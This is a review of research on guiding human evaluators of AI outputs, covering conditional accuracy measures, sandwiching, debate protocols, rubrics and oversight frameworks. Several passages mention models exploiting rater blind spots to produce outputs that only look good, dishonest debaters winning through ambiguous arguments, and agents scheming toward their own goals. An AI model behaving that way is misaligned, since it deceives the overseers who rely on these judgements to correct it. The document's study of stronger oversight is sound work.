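# Guiding human evaluators of AI outputs through structured steps and standards: designs and evidence

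## What guided evaluation is and how its success is measured

Scaffolded evaluation means leading a person through set steps when they judge an AI system's output, with stated standards or help at each step, instead of asking only for a verdict. This person is called the evaluator or, in many studies, the rater. "Scaffolded evaluation" is a convenient label rather than the name of an established method. The relevant work comes mostly from research on human–AI decision-making and on scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably without help. Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight".

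Someone with no legal training might have to judge an AI's answer to a multiple-choice question on the law of evidence, such as whether a court may admit a second-hand statement. The AI has picked option A and given its reasons. Without guidance, the evaluator reads the answer, finds it fluent and probably accepts it. With guidance, the evaluator first records how likely each option seems, then reads the AI's answer, receives a list of points to look up, searches the web for about twenty minutes, and only then gives a final probability.

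Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, ran an experiment much like this with 106 freelancers, who judged answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Guidance did not ensure correct judgments. One participant relied heavily on the suggested points for an evidence-law question and became more confident in a wrong answer, explaining, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

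### Where human judgements enter, and why they fail

During training by reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters share a blind spot, training rewards the model for exploiting it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as behaviour that "looks good" without being good. During testing, people attack a model to find its weaknesses, audit its transcripts for deception and write answer keys for automated tests. After release, human monitors review the actions of AI agents, and users decide whether to act on what a chatbot tells them.

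The most obvious reason these judgements fail is limited expertise. Another freelancer could not follow a legal question and sided with the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct". GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so this is a sensible way to guess a single answer, but it is useless for oversight because an evaluator who reasons this way will never find an error.

Evaluators also have limited attention. Outputs get longer and more complex with each generation of models. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds that AI systems act at a pace and scale that make them hard to supervise. Older research on cockpits and control rooms found that operators monitor machines less well under heavy load, and least well when they trust the machine most.

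Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs and discount the rest. The two can work in sequence, so that an evaluator first assumes the machine is right and then discounts contrary evidence while checking. Recchia and colleagues found that web research raised participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer on average even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some of that rise may be reasonable, because a person who looks for a flaw and finds none has grounds for more confidence, provided the search could have revealed the flaw. In surgery or contract law, a layperson with twenty minutes often can't do such a search.

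### Four things a scaffold can add

A scaffold can add an order of steps, standards to apply, information or assistance, and a way to combine several judgements. Most designs mix these, and when a study changes two at once, we can't tell which one affected the result.

An order of steps sets what the evaluator sees and does, and when. The most common rule is that people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 20 of them followed this rule. Researchers need the first answer to see whether people change their minds. This means the comparison group in such an experiment already has some scaffolding. Both of the freelancer groups gave an initial probability and differed only in the list of points to look up, so the experiment tests the list and not whether committing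 first is a good idea.

Standards are the criteria the evaluator applies. They may be a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with levels or examples for scoring an output. Some are contextual norms, which depend on the setting, such as a professional duty, a local policy, or what the affected people may expect. For the evidence-law answer, a standard might require the answer to name the rule it relies on and the rule to hold in the court concerned. Standards are hard to test because they partly determine what counts as a right answer, and where people dispute the norm, the answer key is itself somebody's judgement.

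Assistance is anything an AI shows evaluators to help them judge, such as evidence, arguments, candidate answers or sub-questions. Its weakness is that it often comes from the system being evaluated or a closely related one. For example, GPT-4 wrote both the answers that the freelancers judged and the checklists for them.

After individuals have finished judging, researchers may combine their judgements by taking the most common answer among several raters, or apply routing, a rule that decides item by item whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Either can improve the final result without any one person judging better, so researchers can easily credit the improvement to the wrong cause. Shi and colleagues nearly made this mistake because older ratings had slipped into their unassisted group. On one dataset, that group had about seven ratings per question, compared with about three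 in the assisted groups. A vote among seven people is more accurate than a vote among three, so the unassisted group looked better only because it had more ratings per question. The team found the problem and removed the old data.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 items, and for each item the evaluator chooses between two possible answers. One evaluator accepts all of the model's answers. Another catches 10 of the model's 20 errors but also rejects 10 of its 80 right answers.

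| Evaluator | Right where the AI is right | Right where the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Catches half the errors | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% |

The two evaluators have the same overall accuracy, but the first has contributed nothing, since accepting every AI answer would give the same result. Shi and colleagues distinguish them with two conditional measures. Accuracy when the AI is wrong (q0) is the share of the AI's errors on which the evaluator still reaches the right answer. Accuracy when the AI is right (q1) is the share of the AI's correct answers on which the evaluator is also right. The first evaluator has q0 = 0 and q1 = 1, and the second has q0 = 0.5 and q1 = 0.875.

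Overall accuracy is the sum of the two, weighted by how often each case comes up. If p is the share of items the AI gets right, then:

overall accuracy = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0

For the second evaluator, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. With these weights, a one-point gain in q1 cancels a four-point loss in q0. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would cancel a nineteen-point loss. So the more often the model is right, the less overall accuracy depends on whether evaluators catch its errors.

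Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. With two options, the over-reliance rate is 1 − q0 and the under-reliance rate is 1 − q1. With more than two, 1 − q0 can exceed the over-reliance rate, because an evaluator can reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick a different wrong one.

Studies need to report both measures, because a design that merely makes people suspicious will raise q0, and the harm is visible only in q1. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance, although some used other measures that capture similar information. Trust ratings can't replace these measures. Neither can the rate at which people agree with the AI, because it counts agreement with right and wrong answers equally.

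A high q1 can also overstate how much the scaffold helped, since the evaluator may have known the answer anyway. Studies that record a first answer can measure how many people who started out wrong switched when the AI was right, and how many who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

The problem also occurs in real data. Shi and colleagues collected judgements on 3,957 items related to AI safety and took the most common answer of three raters on each. These answers were right on 62.5% of items when raters had no assistance and on 61.7% when they saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. With assistance, accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong (q0) fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while accuracy on the items it got right (q1) rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, so the smaller gain applied to more items and almost cancelled the loss.

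The researchers have no record of assigning raters to conditions at random, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop in q0. They also defined "wrong" by the answer Sonnet gave when asked on its own, which could differ from the suggestions raters saw. The size of the drop still matters for combining people with AI. Unassisted committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, so a perfect routing rule would have reached 78.0% accuracy. At the lower q0, committees would be right where Sonnet is wrong on only about 7% of items.

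### What a fair test compares

Measuring q0 requires someone who knows which of the AI's answers are wrong, on a task where the evaluators do not. The usual way to arrange this is sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that is more able than they are but less able than the experts who check the result. The name refers to the model's position between the two groups. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had sketched something similar in 2019. Bowman and colleagues ran a first demonstration in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people who could chat with an unreliable model scored higher than the model did alone and higher than they did unaided.

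The design simulates a future in which no expert is better than the model, which becomes harder to do as models improve. Shi and colleagues screened more than forty candidate test sets, and the most common reason for dropping one was that models already did too well on it. Their screening model scored 95.8% on one test for hidden flaws in code. Because of this screening, the remaining material is hard for AI. Values of q0 measured on it may not apply to everyday work, where errors are rarer and evaluators have less reason to expect them.

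When a task has an answer key, a scaffold needs to be compared with three things: the unaided human, the AI alone, and simple deference to the AI. An experiment in an earlier, longer version of the freelancer paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, shows why one comparison is not enough. The 192 participants answered two-option questions, chosen so that the model got 75% right. They scored 55% unaided and 71% after conversing with the model, which is a large improvement but still 4 points below the model's own score.

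Comparing AI-assisted people with unaided people is a fair test only if the unaided people have adequate time and tools. In the freelancer experiment, ten extra people worked with web search but no AI. They averaged 73%, level with the two groups who saw GPT-4's answers. The group was very small, and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%. Still, a comparison with people who had no search and little time would have made the AI's help look far more valuable than it was.

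Simple deference scores the same as the AI alone if evaluators see exactly the answers on which the AI is scored, but often they do not. In the 192-person experiment, the model sometimes argued for the right answer in conversation after giving the wrong one when asked directly. In many debate experiments, researchers assign the AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a person who always defers scores 50% and is easy to beat. Deference is much harder to beat when the AI is a deployed system that is usually right.

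Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any new procedure with open consultancy, in which evaluators see only the answer the AI chose and its argument for that answer. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a scalable-oversight procedure had outperformed open consultancy.

Partial deference is harder to rule out. Someone who answers when they know and otherwise accepts the AI's answer can beat both the unaided human and the AI without examining any arguments. This gain comes from knowledge the person has and the model lacks, so it will shrink as models learn more.

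The largest survey of such comparisons, now partly out of date, is a meta-analysis that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024. MIT Sloan reported that it drew 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. They did worse on decisions but better on creating content. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. The overall deficit disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23. The meta-analysis measured overall performance, so it doesn't show how many AI errors people caught.

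In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human-AI combination performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got both, it performed 0.30 better, although that estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

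## Proposals for guiding human evaluators

### Irving and Askell's call for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued that AI safety researchers needed to put more effort into the human side of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. Most of these researchers worked on machine learning, which had not prepared them to run experiments on human judgement, so Irving and Askell asked psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help.

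They gave four reasons why a direct answer might be wrong. Three are bias, missing knowledge and limited capacity to work through a hard question. The fourth is that a correct answer can depend on the community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. To learn the contextual norm, which is what a community thinks is right, a researcher has to ask earlier players how much the trustee *should* return. If the wording changes slightly, to how much most trustees *do* return, evaluators will report a habit instead.

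Irving and Askell's remedy was to change the evaluator's task. A researcher can ask whether someone prefers A or B in light of a particular argument, instead of just asking which they prefer. Debate takes this further by having two AI systems argue for different answers while a human judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify both the judge's abilities and the judge's biases. A good judge could follow arguments they would never have thought of, but a biased judge would reward debaters for playing to the bias. Their stated intuition was that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability and fails when they are below it, but they did not know whether people are above it.

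AI systems in 2019 could not hold such a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. They had tried this informally by having experts debate theoretical computer science before a lay judge, with one expert lying. In one debate, the judge had little chance to speak, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert did not notice the misunderstanding and so did not correct it. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and both the judge and several people who later read the transcript picked the honest expert. The two debates were about different questions, so the change in procedure may not explain the better result, and Irving and Askell did not offer it as data.

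Many of Irving and Askell's research questions concern who should judge. They asked how well untrained people judge, whether researchers can identify the better judges without an answer key, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training helps. They found some hope in forecasting, where some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals do, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. Perhaps researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. However, forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, while people judging an AI's answer to an open question often don't. Irving and Askell therefore suggested starting with questions that have an answer key, much as sandwiching does.

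### The AI Security Institute's research agenda

The Alignment Project is a fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control, backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. In *Cognitive Science*, which covers one of the fund's research areas, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists questions about systematic human error that it wants researchers to answer. Many of these questions develop ideas from Irving and Askell.

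AISI assumes that the raters know less than the model they are judging, that any AI helpers they have are also weaker than the model, and that developers will use the ratings to train it. It treats the problem as mechanism design, a term from economics for choosing the rules of a procedure so that participants with their own limits and motives still produce a good result. Researchers take the raters' flaws as given and look for rules under which the trained model turns out well despite those flaws.

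One of the simplest changes is to have raters state their confidence in each verdict. Suppose two raters choose answer A with 55% confidence and a third chooses B with 95% confidence. A plain vote picks A. If each vote counts in proportion to the log-odds of its confidence, the two votes for A total 0.40 and the vote for B counts for 2.94, so B wins. This weighting is an improvement only if raters who say 95% are correct about 95% of the time. AISI also suggests giving less weight to raters whose confidence is unreliable, which in practice means testing them on items with known answers.

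Assistance can make it harder to use raters' confidence to decide when to rely on their answers. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters whom an AI led through subtasks reported more confidence than unassisted raters. A rule that took the answer of the human or the AI, whichever was more confident, therefore chose these raters more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than those the same rule produced with unassisted raters. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the extra confidence did not improve accuracy.

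Pooling combines several people's separate judgements of an item. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote makes good judgements better and bad ones worse. With two options and three independent raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each rater is right on 80% of the items the AI gets right (q1) and 40% of the items it gets wrong (q0), voting raises q1 to about 90% and lowers q0 to about 35%. So pooling can make oversight worse on the errors that fool most people. Raters who have all read the same fluent answer are also not independent, which shrinks the benefit on the other items.

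AISI also asks whether raters should discuss an item before rating it, since other research has found that discussion can greatly affect a group's accuracy. Irving and Askell describe a data-labelling study in which people answered alone, then pairs who disagreed discussed the item and could change their answers. Keeping the first answers lets researchers check whether the discussion corrected mistakes or just spread the view of the most confident person.

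Raters who take more time to reflect produce fewer ratings. AISI points to work suggesting that people should decide quickly on very easy and very hard choices and spend their time on the ones in between. A rater following this advice would first sort items by difficulty, whereas a fixed time limit treats every item the same. It isn't clear that people can do this sorting. In Shi and colleagues' data, large increases in rating time did not reliably come with higher accuracy.

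One proposal is to let evaluators question the model as well as read its output. AISI wants to know which questions work best and whether people ask them. A question is informative if a model that is wrong would answer it differently from one that is right, so asking "are you sure?" may reveal very little.

A rater assistant, an AI that helps people judge another AI's output, gives evaluators a second source to weigh. AISI asks whether people ignore it or follow it uncritically. The information the assistant shows may matter as much as how good the assistant is. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its verdict.

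AISI also notes that people can sometimes tell whether an expert is trustworthy from tone or confidence, even in a field they don't know. It suggests that researchers might find similar signals in AI models, possibly with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Tone seems a poor training signal, since a model can learn to sound trustworthy without becoming more accurate.

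AISI wants to test scalable oversight protocols with human participants, including protocols that current models cannot yet carry out. Earlier human studies at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. To address the ambiguity, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy can't adjust its answers to what has happened since. Human debaters can't be copied, so experiments with people can only approximate this. AISI also lists prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol that has theoretical support as a solution to the hidden-flaw problem but has not been tested empirically. Finally, AISI wants to know whether small changes to a case would flip the outcome, which researchers could check by giving people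 slightly altered versions of the same material.

Many of these protocols split a hard question into parts for a person to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) challenges the assumption that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each part. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, or secretly working towards its own goals. If the judge gets this wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be invalid. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether that holds for alignment research.

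### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

AISI's agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle discover. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Irving and colleagues, covers a wider range of difficulties and argues for a research programme on five bottlenecks in human supervision. The table gives an example of each bottleneck and a scaffold that could address it. The examples and pairings are an interpretation.

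| Bottleneck | Example | Scaffold that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | A rater's estimate drifts towards a number the AI mentioned | A fixed order of steps, with a private judgement first |
| Plural and contested values | Raters disagree about whether a joke is acceptable | A written standard for the setting, and a record of disagreement |
| Limited attention and throughput | A monitor has hundreds of harmless logs to read before a harmful one | Routing that sends people only the doubtful items |
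| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A reviewer can't picture what would have happened if an agent had acted differently | Prompts to compare alternatives, or simulated outcomes |
| Expertise-limited verification | A layperson can't tell whether surgical advice is sound | Evidence, sub-questions or opposing arguments |

Different biases in human judgement need different remedies. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists three that could distort the ratings used in training. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two answers people prefer. A number can pull people's estimates towards it (anchoring). People also stop searching once they find something good enough. Making a private estimate first should help with anchoring, but it does nothing to keep people searching. A list of required checks seems more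 promising for that.

Contested values pose a different problem because disagreement between raters may not be an error. The workshop proposal describes values as depending on context, varying across people and cultures, and changing over time. If two communities hold different standards, a majority vote applies the larger community's standard to both. A rubric also requires someone to choose a standard, but it makes that standard visible so that people can object to it.

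Specific rules seem easier to apply than vague ones, but it takes more of them to cover the same ground, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) warns that a person can keep only a handful in mind. Raters in that study saw at most five rules at a time. An evaluator with thirty precise criteria might apply each one more consistently but still miss more errors because there are too many to keep in mind.

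### Guiding people who oversee AI systems in use

The proposals so far mostly aim to improve the ratings that train a model. People who oversee a hiring tool or a diagnostic system also have to act on what they find. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

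*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework prompted partly by requirements like this one. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign and train people for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In the least demanding form, people take over when the system fails. In a more demanding form, they detect the system's errors, and in the most demanding, people and AI together outperform either alone.

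The overseer works in a loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, and intervening. For example, a radiologist using an AI tool that flags possible bleeding in brain scans might notice a false alarm, judge that it could lead to unnecessary treatment, decide to override the tool, and correct the report. The result feeds into the next round of monitoring.

Gaube and colleagues set out preconditions for both monitoring and intervention. For monitoring, the relevant information has to be available, and overseers have to notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there has to be a workable action they can take. These conditions can help diagnose why a scaffold failed. For example, a checklist may help a reviewer notice a warning sign, but not if the sign never appears on the screen, and noticing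 it won't help if the reviewer has no authority to reject the output.

They also treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of picking out a signal from noise. The signal is an AI error, so when there are two possible answers, q0 is the hit rate and 1 − q1 is the false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the amount of evidence they want before objecting. The earlier evaluator caught half of the AI's errors and rejected 10 of its 80 right answers. If a warning makes this person more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the theory's standard model predicts that catching 70% of errors would mean rejecting about 27% of right answers. Overall accuracy would fall from 80% to about 73%. Better evidence could help the evaluator catch more errors without rejecting more right answers.

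Some failures don't show up in any single output, so even a scaffold that guides a radiologist well through each scan can't catch them. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time review. In systemic oversight, developers look at results across many cases, which might show that accuracy is drifting or that the system treats one group unfairly, and then retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, someone such as a hospital's compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

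To make the framework usable, its creators wrote a template for documenting an organisation's tasks, roles, signals and decision rules. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The trials tested whether the template was workable and revealed such gaps, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors.

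In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what the work is like for evaluators. They ran co-design workshops, in which the likely users of a tool help design it, with four small groups of experts from psychology and computer science. OpenAI's o4-mini had graded 41 student answers to each of two exercises. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check the grades, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they needed and built paper mock-ups of a better interface.

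Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as working out where the AI was weak and looking there for undeserved points, or making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. Some focused on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This probably makes the job more bearable, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be in those tests.

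The participants wanted a clear account of their role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with colleagues and with the AI. Faas and colleagues combined these requests with research on job design to produce twelve considerations for oversight interfaces. Motivation matters because it is one of four conditions for effective oversight that they take from Sterz and colleagues. An overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to see when to do so, be in control of their own conduct, and want to do the job properly. Most scaffolds address the knowledge condition, but a tedious procedure could improve an overseer's knowledge while reducing their motivation to follow it. Paper mock-ups can't show how these effects would balance, so the twelve considerations still need testing against error rates.

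### The objection that oversight gives false assurance

Critics of mandatory oversight worry that it will look like a safeguard when it isn't one. If reviewers can't tell good outputs from bad, their approval adds nothing, but the organisation can point to a human who approved the decision. Gaube and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing Ben Green's argument that overseers can create an illusion of control and Madeleine Elish's that individual overseers may become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. A scaffold could add to the problem, since a completed checklist looks like proof of careful review.

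There is some evidence that even expert reviewers struggle. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to make their own assessment did not improve oversight. The researchers conclude that malfunctions may be hard for physicians to detect, and that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability because they can monitor a system across many patients. They caution that the physicians might do better with more information about each patient or with dedicated training.

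Working conditions can make detection even harder. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert when they monitor passively for long periods, and that productivity targets may reward them for accepting the AI's output quickly. Over time, using AI can also erode the expertise needed to oversee it, because people get less practice at the underlying task.

Gaube and colleagues answer that organisations must evaluate oversight rather than assume that it works, which means measuring its effectiveness and clearly defining who is responsible for what. For systems of many interacting agents, where real-time review may be impossible, they suggest adding guardrails before deployment to limit what the agents can do. Evaluating oversight is a reasonable reply to the charge that it is *necessarily* empty, but few organisations may be able to measure its effectiveness, since this requires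 cases where they already know the AI was wrong. Gaube and colleagues also say that criteria for complying with the law are hard to turn into tests, and they leave open what regulators should do where meaningful oversight is not achievable.

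## Written standards fitted to the setting

An evaluator can't apply a law, a professional duty or an office policy to an AI's reply until someone turns it into questions about that reply. The right questions depend on where people will use the reply. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot, "Is coffee good for you?" A reply that mentions antioxidants and alertness would suit many people but be unacceptable for users with certain health conditions.

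Suppose a lifestyle website and a blood-pressure clinic both run chatbots, and both chatbots give that same short reply. Their rubrics might look like this:

| Criterion | Lifestyle website | Blood-pressure clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Names a real benefit | Required, met | Required, met |
| Uses plain language | Required, met | Required, met |
| Explains the effect on blood pressure | Not required | Required, not met |
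| Tells patients when to ask a nurse | Not required | Required, not met |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Every statement in the reply is true in both settings, but the reply fails at the clinic because of what it leaves out. An evaluator who had only the question and the reply would have no reason to notice the omission.

### Turning a norm into a rubric

To write the clinic's rubric, someone would first collect its patient leaflets and ask the nurses why they give the advice they do. Their reasons help with cases the leaflets don't cover. For example, if the nurses are concerned that caffeine can raise blood pressure for a few hours, the standard should also cover questions about energy drinks.

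The next step is to write criteria, with levels and examples, that an evaluator can check one at a time. For the effect on blood pressure, a reply might score 0 if it doesn't mention it, 1 if it gives a vague warning, and 2 if it explains the effect and what the patient should do. Two nurses then separately score the same set of old replies. If they disagree about "people with health conditions should be careful", the writer adds that sentence to the rubric as an example of level 1 and tests the new version on fresh replies, because retesting on the old ones would show only that the writer had fixed the known disagreements.

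Score levels need careful definitions because evaluators fill gaps with their own experience. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, reports that in some studies evaluators interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to tell neighbouring scores apart. It recommends specific items, a clear meaning and example replies for each level, and training for evaluators.

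Written levels seem to make AI graders more consistent too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two AI models graded how serious 171 omissions from clinical notes were. They agreed 66% of the time, but much of that could be luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The first pair of graders had a kappa of only 0.18, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. A second pair, using a written severity rubric, had a kappa of 0.66. The rubric may not explain the whole difference, because the first two graders came from the same model family and the second two came from different families.

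The rubric also made both graders harsher. If people respond the same way, a rubric could raise the share of AI errors they catch (q0) and lower their accuracy on the AI's correct answers (q1) without making them better at telling correct answers from errors.

It also matters whether the people writing the standards have seen the replies. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had annotators write two to ten yes/no checks from the user's instruction alone, so that they couldn't tailor the checks to a reply they liked. The checks included requirements the user had only implied, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

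A drawback of writing standards in advance is that people often discover what they care about when they see something go wrong. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts, lay users and five AI models to write criteria for tasks in nutrition and maths teaching, first from the prompt and then after reading an output. The criteria changed between the two stages, which researchers call criteria drift. Experts wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions, lay users cared more about usability, and the models mostly wrote low-level procedural checks. After reading the outputs, people added criteria in response to errors and gaps, but the models did not.

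In the second stage, all three groups also wrote criteria about features that were already in the output. Criteria written at this stage are therefore risky if nobody tests them on other outputs. It would be sensible for experts to write the first version before seeing any outputs, then revise it using some outputs and test it on different ones.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* questions whether people should score long replies against a rubric at all. It argues that they are bad at reducing a long reply and a complex rubric to a single number, and proposes that experts instead list the information a good answer must contain and an AI search the replies for it. For example, a nurse would decide that replies about coffee must mention blood pressure, but wouldn't have to read hundreds of them to see whether they did. Someone would still need to check a sample of the AI's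 matches.

### Kaleidoscope, a workflow for local rubrics

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a tool that combines many of these steps. Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* as a way for product teams to test a chatbot against their own users and policies. They note that a maths tutor may need to show every step of a solution, while a human-resources assistant may need to give short answers grounded in policy.

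A team starts by describing its chatbot, uploading any source documents and choosing or writing rubrics. An AI then generates test questions from personas, which are invented users with a background, a way of communicating and a reason for using the chatbot. The questions also vary in length, in language, in how unusual they are and in whether the documents contain the answer.

A human reviewer then labels some or all of the chatbot's replies. The reviewer sees each reply with its key claims highlighted, along with a label suggested by an AI judge (a model that scores outputs). To discourage rubber-stamping, the reviewer has to pick a label from the rubric's options instead of just approving the suggestion. When checking accuracy, the reviewer labels each claim separately, and if any claim is unsupported, the whole reply is labeled inaccurate.

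Kaleidoscope uses these labels to decide whether AI judges may score the remaining replies. It sets up three candidate judges for each rubric and compares their labels with the reviewer's using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with what share of the items that deserve the label it finds. Judges that score above 0.5 vote on the result, and if none does, the system withholds its automated score.

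This threshold is low. If a rubric has two labels and reviewers use them equally often, a judge that picks labels at random will score about 0.5. The threshold is even less informative when reviewers check few replies. In the pilot, testers completed about 12 evaluation runs and reviewed about 40 replies, or three or four per run. Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as a local quality check, not proof that a judge is correct, and teams can raise it.

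The suggested labels weaken the check further. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, found that people who saw AI suggestions adopted many of them, which moved their labels towards the model's. Models seemed much more accurate when measured against these labels, with F1 rising by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The suggestions made annotators more confident but did not save them time. Kaleidoscope's requirement to pick a label may reduce this effect, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

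The three-week pilot covered a finance-claims bot, a human-resources bot, a procurement bot and a general staff assistant. Eight people took part, and five of the six who answered the questionnaire said that Kaleidoscope helped them evaluate more efficiently. The pilot also showed that the first version generated too many unusual test questions, so the team changed the default so that 70% were typical questions that the chatbot's documents could answer. Tan and colleagues say that the pilot was not a controlled comparison with manual evaluation and did not validate the evaluations' correctness.

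The agreement figures come from a separate development set of 108 question-answer pairs. Four AI systems produced the answers: a driving tutor, a housing adviser, a career adviser and an adviser on responsible AI. Two people independently labelled every pair on 14 dimensions. Their agreement varied a lot, with a kappa of 0.67 on whether an answer was well structured but only 0.32 on whether it was specific. No judge could therefore have agreed closely with both people about specificity.

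When a single AI call scored several dimensions at once, the best judges' agreement with the two people ranged from 0.82 for bias to 0.17 for coherence. When a judge scored only one dimension, the best kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.56 for empathy and from 0.34 to 0.38 for verbosity, although the best model also changed, which may explain some of the gain. Longer instructions did not reliably improve agreement. Agreement on the relevance dimensions fell by about a fifth over three rounds of added definitions, examples and checks.

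Both annotators used the criteria throughout, so the 108 pairs can't show whether the criteria improved their judgements.

### Editorial standards from expert interviews

Kaleidoscope relies on product teams to know what a good answer looks like. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) start with people who have made such decisions for a living, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. Forum AI, where several of the researchers work, has spent several hundred hours interviewing experts in different fields.

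Interviewers give experts real AI outputs and ask what they noticed, what they compared each output with, and what would have changed their minds. This brings out reasons that experts may not mention when asked for general principles. A small team then looks for patterns across the interviews and drafts standards, each with a rating scale and space for the rater's reasons. Other experts apply the draft to examples. If they keep disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrites its definition or scale.

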